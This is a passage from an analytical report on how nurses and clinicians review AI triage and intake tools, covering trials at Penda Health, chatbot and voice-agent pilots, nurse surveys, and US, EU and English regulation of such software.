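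The left-in-red rate is a kind of agreement rate and has the same weakness. A clinician can turn an alert from red to yellow by correcting the treatment, by adding a missing detail to the note, or by giving up a sound decision. One user complained that the tool raised red alerts for prescribing injections even when the record showed the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. A clinician worried about her ranking might switch to tablets just to clear the alert.

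The reviewers' ratings help in interpreting the colours:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Red alerts marked riskier decisions, but the reviewers found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, so some clinicians who ignored an alert were probably right. About one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green result contained an error. A clinician who assumes that a green tick means no error may stop looking for these mistakes, which would be an omission error. The colours did not help with the choice of tests, where errors were about equally common under all three.

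The table combines data from clinicians who saw the colours and clinicians who did not. It shows how often the tool was wrong but not how often clinicians accepted its wrong advice, which Korom and colleagues did not count.

Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on visits with AI Consult, compared with 13.0 minutes without it. The difference was greatest in visits where the model ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with its advice.

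The study found no clear difference in harm. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About six in ten patients did not answer. Patients' reports were also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than other patients to look for help elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

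Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this happened in the first weeks, when the alerts did not appear reliably. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after the model had raised red alerts that no one could see. Staff can report only the problems they notice, so the 12 reports probably miss some cases.

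OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A later trial had a more independent review of outcomes.

### The randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more specialised or emergency care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

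Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to return regardless of their treatment, the AI group's unadjusted failure rate would look worse than it should.

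The trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure, since the estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

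The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. This is only partly reassuring, because the trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, the patients for whom a triage error would be most dangerous.

Reviewers again preferred the records that clinicians wrote with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Agweyu and colleagues found no such improvement in particular decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Those comparisons were imprecise and could have missed a real gain, but the contrast still adds to the doubt about how much of the improvement was in the notes rather than the care. The slowdown seen in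 the earlier study had almost disappeared, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The trial also examined bad advice more closely than the earlier study did. A panel of six family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

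At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been to good advice, because only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or unsafe. In many of these cases, clinicians presumably ignored the advice or acted on only part of it. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance at Penda. Unlike in the 2025 study, clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool. They had also made their own decision before receiving the model's advice, which probably makes advice easier to reject than a draft that arrives first.

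Overreliance could still have been serious in the few cases where the advice was unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues charted each alert by the quality of the advice and the clinician's response, so they did count how often clinicians accepted unsafe advice. But they discuss only the totals, which are consistent with clinicians following all 42 unsafe pieces of advice or none. Even with that count, 42 cases can give only a rough rate. If clinicians had followed half of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The review also covered only red alerts, so it couldn't include a dangerous plan that the model had marked green.

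### Intake before the visit

In a Chinese trial by Wan and colleagues (2024), nurses at an outpatient reception desk worked directly with a language model. In a later trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients rather than staff talked to the model, a chatbot called PreA, before seeing a specialist. PreA took their history, suggested a preliminary diagnosis and tests, and wrote a report for the doctor.

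In a randomised trial at two health centres, 2,069 patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or saw one of 111 specialists in 24 fields without it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA alone, compared with 4.41 without it. Doctors rated the coordination of care higher with PreA, at 3.69 compared with 1.73, and patients found communication easier.

Saving 76 seconds of a four-and-a-half-minute consultation is a large gain for a busy clinic. But the time saved does not by itself show whether the doctor no longer had to ask routine questions or stopped asking the question that would have exposed an error in the report.

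Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff, and the researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot can work by itself. That conclusion holds for speed and for how people felt about the visit. But staff who help patients answer questions might also prevent rare, serious omissions, and these would hardly affect the average consultation time. None of the three main outcomes counted the wrong statements in PreA's reports that specialists accepted.

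### The Duke telephone agent

*AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending a voice agent to eight locations after a pilot. The agent, Sage, answers patients' calls, collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests before they reach triage nurses. The share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%. Yesil also reports a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about 17 hours a week at each location.

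Sage makes a triage decision even without proposing an acuity level when it treats a call as administrative, because the call then bypasses the nurse. A woman on chemotherapy might call to move an appointment and mention that she has felt hot since yesterday. Yesil warns that even a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in such patients. If Sage books the new appointment and passes nothing on, the nurse has no draft to reject.

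The drop from 75% to 26% means that about 490 fewer of every 1,000 calls go directly to a nurse. If Sage overlooked an urgent symptom in one in 100 of those calls, about five patients per 1,000 calls would be affected. The one-in-100 rate is invented, and the true rate could be far lower or higher. Some of those callers would have hidden or forgotten the symptom when speaking to a nurse too.

Ellipsis Health executives told Fierce Healthcare that Sage, the company's AI care manager, can adjust its tone to a patient's emotional state (*Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*). A sympathetic voice may encourage callers to say more, but the software still has to recognise which details are urgent.

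Yesil reports figures on workload, but none on how accurately Sage sorted the calls, on harm to patients, or on wrong decisions that staff accepted. Yesil recommends tracking whether the agent passes on the right patients and what happens to them. The nurses' records would not be enough for this, because the worst errors would be in calls that no nurse received. Someone would have to listen to a sample of those calls.

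## Surveys, interviews and incident reports from nurses

Trials and software logs record what a nurse entered, but not whether she felt free to disagree with the tool or what she feared would happen if she did. Surveys, interviews and press reports give some idea of this, but most concern older software or plain text messaging rather than language models.

### A survey of triage nurses in Shanghai

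In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed triage nurses at nine emergency departments that were piloting the same AI tool. The tool uses the patient's vital signs and the wording of the complaint to recommend one of four urgency levels, which the nurse can accept, question or override. Of 196 eligible nurses, 162 gave usable answers between June and August 2025, and all had used the tool for at least three months.

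The questionnaire measured six things, each with three statements that nurses rated from 1 to 7. Psychological safety meant nurses' sense that they could use, question or override the tool, or report concerns about it, without blame or punishment. Perceived risk meant worry about clinical errors, unclear law and professional responsibility. The questionnaire also measured how well the tool suited triage work, how clear its reasons were, nurses' attitudes to it, and their intention to keep using it.

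| Association | Standardised coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with triage work and attitude | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
| Psychological safety and attitude | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Clear reasons and attitude | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Attitude and intention to use | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Perceived risk and the strength of the attitude–intention link | −0.14 | −0.26 to 0.02 |

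A coefficient of 0.40 means nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had attitudes about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable, other things being equal. Jiang and colleagues did not test a direct link between psychological safety and intention. Multiplying the two coefficients along the path through attitude gives an implied association between the two of about 0.25.

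Attitude predicted intention less strongly among nurses who perceived more risk (0.49) than among those who perceived less (0.77). One significance test gave a p-value of 0.039, but the confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

The nurses answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show cause and effect. Feeling safe may make nurses like the tool, or nurses who like the tool may give favourable answers to every question about it.

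The survey also provides no information about error rates. To calculate how often nurses accept wrong advice, researchers need the tool's recommendation, the nurse's decision and a reference level for the same patients. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on accuracy and no detailed records of disagreement. Intention to use can't replace these data, because nurses could strongly agree that they mean to go on using a tool whether they catch most of its errors or hardly any.

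### Unclear authority to disagree

*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from late 2025 with 18 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used an AI triage tool. The nurses expected or found benefits such as quicker decisions and more consistent triage. But one said that so many windows popped up while she entered a patient's details that five or six people were queuing by the time she finished.

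Nurses who had used the tool could change its triage level when they disagreed with it, but no clear rule defined the limits of that authority. Nurses also did not know who would be responsible if something went wrong. One asked who would answer for a delay if a nurse had strictly followed the system's prompts. That nurse's other remarks suggest that the hospital had not yet introduced the tool and that the nurse was anticipating a problem rather than reporting one.

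Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the tool because they lack experience, while senior nurses may hesitate to correct it because they fear a dispute. If so, an experienced nurse could recognise a wrong draft and still confirm it. None of the nurses quoted describes doing this, but they may have been reluctant to admit it because head nurses helped recruit the participants.

In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) heard similar concerns about responsibility from 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. The participants also worried about AI errors that sound confident. The study did not require them to have used an AI tool.

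Some American nurses report that they cannot change the software's output. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses in early 2024. Where employers used software to predict outcomes or complications, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores. Where devices captured images and sound to assess pain or wounds, 29% said they could not change the result. Both figures are well below half, although an article in American Nurse claims that most nurses can't override the algorithm.

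A nurse who cannot edit a low risk score can still act against it by calling a doctor. A locked triage level would be more serious, because the level determines how long the patient waits.

The union's survey covered computer-generated handover reports, which are similar to AI-written summaries. About 12% of respondents received them, and 48% of those nurses said the reports did not match their own assessment. Jeff Breslin, a union vice-president who works at a Michigan hospital, said he had seen reports that omitted Covid-19 or a severely weakened immune system. When a report and a nurse disagree, the nurse may be the one who is wrong. The union was also campaigning for a pause in the use of AI in healthcare, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

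### Losing the caller's voice

Luo and Lu took the phrase "clinical ear" from *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden* (Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd, 2025). Rydell and colleagues interviewed six primary care nurses in 2019 and 2020. The nurses had moved some of their triage from the telephone to chat messages and forms that patients filled in, without using a language model.

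Nurses listened for breathing, coughing, pain and mood on the telephone, but when patients wrote instead, the nurses had to work out what they meant. One nurse said that people with a blocked nose tick "breathing difficulties" and then chest pain as well. One patient's description of abdominal pain led a nurse to book a same-day emergency appointment, but the patient did not reply until several days later and missed it.

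In both examples, the text made the patient seem sicker than they probably were. The opposite error would be harder for a nurse to describe in an interview. If a patient plays down a serious symptom and the nurse advises rest, the nurse may never hear what happened next.

The nurses compensated by asking more questions, telephoning the patient, or booking an appointment when they weren't confident in their assessment. They telephoned whenever they suspected a risk of suicide. A language model that takes the history by text could cause the same loss of information and make it harder to notice. If the patient with a blocked nose ticks "breathing difficulties" and the model writes "patient reports shortness of breath", an ambiguous tick looks like a clinical finding. A nurse who has only a few seconds to confirm the summary doesn't have time to telephone the patient and check.

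Text also let patients send photographs of rashes, which they often struggled to describe by telephone, and gave nurses more time to think and consult colleagues. Some nurses preferred writing. The study is small, and a nurse at each centre chose the participants, so it can show what nurses may lose but not whether their triage became less accurate.

### Adam Hart and the sepsis alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes an incident a few years earlier involving Adam Hart, who has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada for 14 years. He was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, following protocol, told him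 to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were not working properly and might not clear so much fluid, which could then collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

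The software flagged sepsis, but the instruction to give fluids came from the protocol and the charge nurse. The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct and the mistake was giving the standard treatment to a patient it didn't suit. A hospital that tested only the accuracy of its alerts would miss this kind of error.

This is one nurse's account, and it concerns an older kind of alert, not a language model. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Hart believed the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication, but nobody can know whether they would have. A retelling on Nurse.org, *AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with Fluids*, nonetheless states as fact that the patient avoided a fatal complication.

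Stories like this one also reach the press because the nurse refused. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had struggled to breathe, colleagues might have blamed the patient's failing kidneys and never mentioned the alert.

### Who answers for the decision

Hart's hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, said that decisions remain with its care teams. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Epic, which sells a widely used sepsis model, responded to criticism of the model's accuracy by citing studies that found better outcomes and a newer version that it says performs better. Epic's reply did not address who is responsible when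 a nurse follows a wrong alert.

Euronews (2025) reports that hospitals say AI helps nurses work more efficiently and eases burnout and understaffing. Nursing unions respond that it overrides nurses' expertise and makes care worse. Aretha Morgan, a nurse and union board member in New York, said in a National Nurses United announcement that employers use these technologies to erode nurses' ability to use their clinical judgement. Scientific American adds that clinicians have to deal with the consequences when an alert is hard to explain.

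Both sides may be right, because a hospital's policy can give the nurse the final decision while a superior's order or a long queue makes it hard for her to act on her own judgment. Hart refused the order, but the patient's treatment changed only when a doctor happened to overhear. A hospital could find out whether nurses have the final decision in practice by checking whether they can change a triage level without a manager's approval, and what happened to those who recently did. Neither the union's survey nor the hospitals' statements show how often nurses face discipline for following a tool or for overriding it.

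Hospitals sometimes abandon tools that nurses doubt. UC Davis Health in California spent about a year trying BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague and felt that managers saw nurses who questioned it as resistant to technology. The hospital decided against the sensor because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

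In a report from a meeting of nursing leaders, the American Nurses Association (2026) lists overreliance on AI and unclear accountability and liability among the main risks. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) adds that it is unclear how nurses, institutions and developers share liability, and that this uncertainty could put nurses' licences at risk. The association currently holds that nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers. In a January white paper, ANA-New York (2026) calls the nurse "the last line of defense" and states that nurses are still responsible for their actions.

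This position defends nurses' authority, but it also makes them answerable for errors they may have had no way to detect. If a model's summary omits a symptom and the nurse can't open the patient's original answers, holding her accountable won't improve later summaries. Unexplained recommendations cause a similar problem. In the University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse*, Patricia Ball Dunlap, who worked on an expert analysis of AI and nursing ethics, warns that nurses may find it harder to stand up for a patient if they can't understand why an algorithm flagged that patient.

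Doctors' and nurses' organisations assign authority differently. The American College of Emergency Physicians and other emergency medicine bodies endorsed a *Statement of Principles* (ACEP, 2026) that calls for emergency physicians to retain authority over patient care decisions and for physicians to lead the governance of AI. In a draft statement on triage, the Emergency Nurses Association (June 2025) instead wrote that AI cannot replace the judgement and real-time involvement of a "competent triage clinician". Unless a hospital reconciles these principles, a triage nurse could be accountable for confirming drafts from a tool that doctors chose and control.

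Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals evaluate "safe harbour" rules, which would protect nurses who followed protocol in good faith if the AI later proves wrong. Such a rule would also need to cover good-faith overrides. If it protected only nurses who accept the tool's advice, it could encourage nurses with doubts to accept, because that would be the safest choice for them. Luo and Lu argue that hospitals should explicitly guarantee the right to override, since nurses without that protection may look obstructive when they challenge a recommendation.

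### Why accepted errors go unreported

Hospitals ask staff to report incidents that harmed patients or could have. The number of these reports that involve language models in intake or triage would be a poor measure of how often the tools cause harm. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on healthcare AI safety, points out that counts of AI-related events come without reliable figures for how often people used the tool, and that the AI's contribution often can't be separated from other causes.

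Incident reports are especially likely to miss errors that nurses accepted. In the invented case of the woman with an aching jaw, the log would show a draft level of 4 and a final level of 4, which looks like successful agreement. Her chart would list fatigue, nausea and normal vital signs, but not the jaw pain. If she collapsed in the waiting room, a colleague reading the chart might conclude that she had deteriorated without warning. The omission would be discovered only if the hospital had kept what she typed and someone compared it with the summary. If the nurse had changed the level to 2, anyone reviewing the log would have seen that the two levels differed. A log of overrides therefore leaves out the errors that nurses accepted.

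Even when staff recognise an error, they may not report it. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes underreporting by nurses to workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. A nurse who reports an error in a draft she accepted is also reporting her own decision to accept it. According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, more than 95% of the harmful events documented in medical records never reach official reports. These findings concern patient safety in general, and the rate for AI-related events could differ.

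A hospital could receive almost no official reports even while its nurses accept hundreds of errors. Suppose nurses confirm 50,000 drafts and accept 1,000 wrong ones, and 20 of those errors cause harm that someone documents in the patient's record. If 5% of documented events reach the official reports, the hospital will receive one report. All of the figures in this example are invented except the 5%.

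A report may also lack the most important detail. After the infant's death in the 2025 Penda Health study, for example, nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the model's alerts. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports include the product and version, the information the tool received, its output, how the user responded, what happened next and, where possible, the number of uses, so that hospitals can calculate a rate. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* supplies a standard form for incidents and near misses involving language models. Better forms would help investigators understand the errors that staff notice, but nurses won't report that a summary omitted a symptom if they never learn of the omission.

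## What regulators require before deployment

Incident reports seldom reveal errors that nurses accept, so patients rely heavily on what a maker must show before a hospital starts using a tool. In the United States, those requirements depend first on whether the software is legally a medical device. Makers of triage software can often argue that it isn't, because a nurse reviews the output.

### The American exemption for decision support

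In 2016 Congress removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption for clinical decision support is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is part of the U.S. Code. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
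2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

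The fourth condition, which matters most for nurse confirmation, concerns what the maker intends. The maker does not have to show that nurses carry out the review or catch errors when they do. A screen with a link to the patient's original answers could satisfy the condition even if no nurse opened the link.

Congress also gave the health secretary a way to bring exempt software back under device law. To do so, the secretary must find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. The secretary considers, among other factors, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

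### What the FDA changed in 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is final but not legally binding. The guidance counts registered nurses and licensed practical nurses as health care professionals. It replaced the 2022 edition, which was stricter in several respects.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
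| Time-critical decisions | Fail conditions 3 and 4 | Fail condition 4 |
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails condition 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails condition 3 | No enforcement for some scores, such as long-term heart risk, but enforcement if the score covers the next 24 hours |
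| Account of how the software works | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include logic or methods |

The FDA issued its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions under condition 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental.

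Both editions discuss automation bias and distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In 2022, the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to pick uncritically from a list, and gave this as a reason to regulate software that produces one answer. The 2026 edition drops that argument. The experiments with planted errors described earlier did not compare a single suggestion with a list, so they don't show which edition is right. In any case, a maker could turn a draft level of 4 into a ranked list of "4, then 3", and a busy nurse might take the top entry.

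The FDA still states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The experiments on time pressure and interruptions gave mixed results, but the FDA's conclusion does not depend on the bias getting worse, because even a sceptical nurse needs time to review the basis of a recommendation.

The legal objection is that Congress never mentioned time in the four conditions. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the 2022 guidance for adding time-critical decisions to the definition of a regulated device. His objection still has some force because the FDA now applies the same test under condition 4. Congress did mention a reasonable opportunity for review, but only as a factor in the slower procedure for bringing exempt software back under device law. This could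 mean that Congress cared about time, or that it wanted the FDA to use that procedure.

### A summary, a triage level and a telephone agent

A summary has the best chance of exemption. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that meet condition 3, although its examples concern hospital discharge rather than intake. Suppose a clinic's model summarizes a patient's form for a nurse who will call the patient that afternoon. The nurse has time to compare the summary with the form, if the software lets her open the form. If she can't open it, the maker would struggle to meet condition 4, because the FDA expects recommendations to be based on inputs that omit nothing material.

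At an emergency desk, the same summary would inform a time-critical decision, so the FDA could treat it as a device. The maker might argue that the summary makes no recommendations and qualifies for a separate exclusion for electronic patient records. That exclusion covers software that displays the equivalent of a paper chart, but not software intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A model that selects which of a patient's symptoms the triage nurse sees is arguably interpreting them, though the guidance does not settle this.

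Software that proposes an ESI level to a nurse at the emergency desk is probably a device, because it gives a single level for a decision about who can safely wait, and the nurse may have only seconds to check it. Using the patient's vital signs would not generally fail condition 1, because the FDA does not generally count single measurements as a pattern, but using a continuous feed from a monitor would. The guidance does not mention ESI. Its closest example, an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre, fails conditions 3 and 4.

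Drafts of level 4 or 5 can be time-critical because the software has to sort patients before anyone knows who is urgent, and a patient wrongly given a 4 may be endangered by waiting. A maker could argue that patients at these levels can wait, but that assumes the draft level is correct.

The FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations would not cover the tool either, because it applies only to software that meets the other conditions. It would also be hard to claim that only one triage level is appropriate for a borderline patient. The FDA has not explained how it will judge such claims, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

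Outside the emergency department, the FDA might not enforce its requirements for the same function. For example, it does not intend to regulate software that recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it will regulate software that does so for back pain after an injury. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* warns that the FDA may change its mind about enforcement, and that software it chooses not to regulate has still not met condition 3.

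US law treats each function of a telephone agent separately. Booking appointments is administrative support, which Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device. Advising a caller to stay at home makes the software a device because the advice goes to a patient instead of a professional. However, the FDA does not enforce device rules against every low-risk product for patients.

An agent's decision that a call need not reach a nurse is harder to classify. The maker will probably call it scheduling, and classification depends heavily on the intended purpose. But if the agent overlooks a symptom, as in the earlier example of the caller on chemotherapy, it has in effect made a triage decision. The exemption for decision support cannot cover that decision, because no professional receives a recommendation to review. An agent that tried to replace the nurse's "clinical ear" by analysing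 coughs would also fail condition 1, since the FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

Under the U.S. Code, when a product has both exempt and regulated functions, the FDA may not regulate the exempt functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the regulated ones. For example, if a model summarises an interview and then bases a triage level on the summary, the FDA can examine how omissions in the summary change the level.

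Software that counts as a device is subject to the rest of device law, which for many products includes FDA review before sale. The guidance does not specify what evidence a triage tool would then need. For exempt software, it says only that developers may sometimes have to run usability tests to check that their design meets condition 4. A tool could go through either route without being tested for how often nurses catch its errors.

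### The end of the federal model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a separate federal programme that certifies electronic record systems. Its earlier HTI-1 rule required makers of certified systems to give users a "model card" with standard information about predictive tools, such as how a tool was developed and tested. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about ONC's plan to abolish them.

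ONC announced that plan in December 2025. Its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, gives three grounds for the whole package of cuts: record systems already had the required features, other rules duplicated the requirements, or the requirements impeded innovation. ONC later removed 14 certification requirements instead of the proposed 34, but it kept the change to the model card. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the final rule abolishes all the information requirements for decision-support tools, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive ones.

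ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, so the old requirements formally remain in force until about the end of the year. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises makers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws.

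A hospital that buys a triage tool in 2027 will therefore have to ask for this information in the contract. The FDA recommends a similar description of the data and validation studies for meeting condition 4, but this matters only to makers that want the exemption. A card would not have helped a nurse judge whether a draft was wrong, but a hospital could have learned from it that nobody had tested the model on children. A buyer needs to know that before nurses start confirming drafts for children.

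### The European Union's AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, along with software that classifies emergency calls or decides which callers should get an ambulance first. Having a nurse confirm the output does not by itself take an emergency triage tool out of this category. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

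Under Article 14, the design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also let them remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty addresses the unclear authority that the nurses in Shanghai described.

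Qazi and colleagues' first trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. A maker that met Article 14 of the EU AI Act with only a warning in its training slides would do little to protect patients. The article's requirement that oversight be effective is more promising, because an assessor could ask a maker to prove it. However, the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

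Makers can also avoid the high-risk category if their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. A summary tool might qualify. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating aspects of their health. Assigning an urgency level fairly clearly counts as profiling, but only shortening a patient's answers may not.

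Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to two different dates.

| Kind of tool | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes urgency levels in an emergency department, or sorts emergency calls | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorts routine clinic messages or advice-line calls, and is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Medical-device law, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
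| Proposes emergency urgency levels and is also such a device | Both | 2 December 2027 is the safer date to plan for |
| Only books appointments | Not high-risk | No date |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to triage tools during the delay. Under its rule for software, programs that provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment are normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess them before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could in triage. Once the AI Act's duties begin, makers can combine the documentation and assessment for both laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly, which would further reduce the overlap.

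Tools already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless the maker later changes the design significantly, though tools meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A hospital that buys early could therefore use a triage tool for years without the protections of Article 14. Since August 2026, however, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. This requirement applies to any telephone agent for patients in the EU, whether or not it is high-risk.

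Buyers should also be careful with claims that a model is aligned with the Act. In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation on the Act's principles and used it to rate 17 language models on questions about nursing people with inflammatory bowel disease. Eleven failed the first stage, which covered safety. The evaluation is useful for choosing a model, but all 27 items rate the model's answers, and none measures whether a nurse would notice a wrong one, which is the subject of Article 14.

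### England's hazard log

In England, organisations that make health software must meet the NHS standard DCB0129, and those that deploy it, such as hospitals, must meet DCB0160. Each organisation must appoint its own clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training, and argue in a written safety case that the remaining risks are acceptable.

The central document is the hazard log. For each hazard, the organisation records the possible causes, the effect on patients, and the measures that control it. It rates severity and likelihood before and after those measures, and keeps the log up to date while the software is in use. An entry for the invented case might look like this:

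| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Summary omits a symptom that would change the urgency level |
| Cause | Model drops the aching jaw while shortening the patient's answers |
| Effect | Staff treat a heart attack as a minor illness, and treatment starts late |
| Control in the design | Patient's own words appear beside the summary, with omitted complaints highlighted |
| Control in the workflow | Nurse asks the patient what is wrong before opening the draft |
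| Evidence | Share of planted omissions that nurses catch |

The last row is an addition for this kind of tool. Without it, an organisation could list "nurse reviews every draft" as a control and lower the likelihood rating. If nurses missed two-thirds of omissions, as doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did with errors in draft replies, 30 dangerous omissions in every 10,000 summaries would become 20 after review, which hardly justifies a lower rating.

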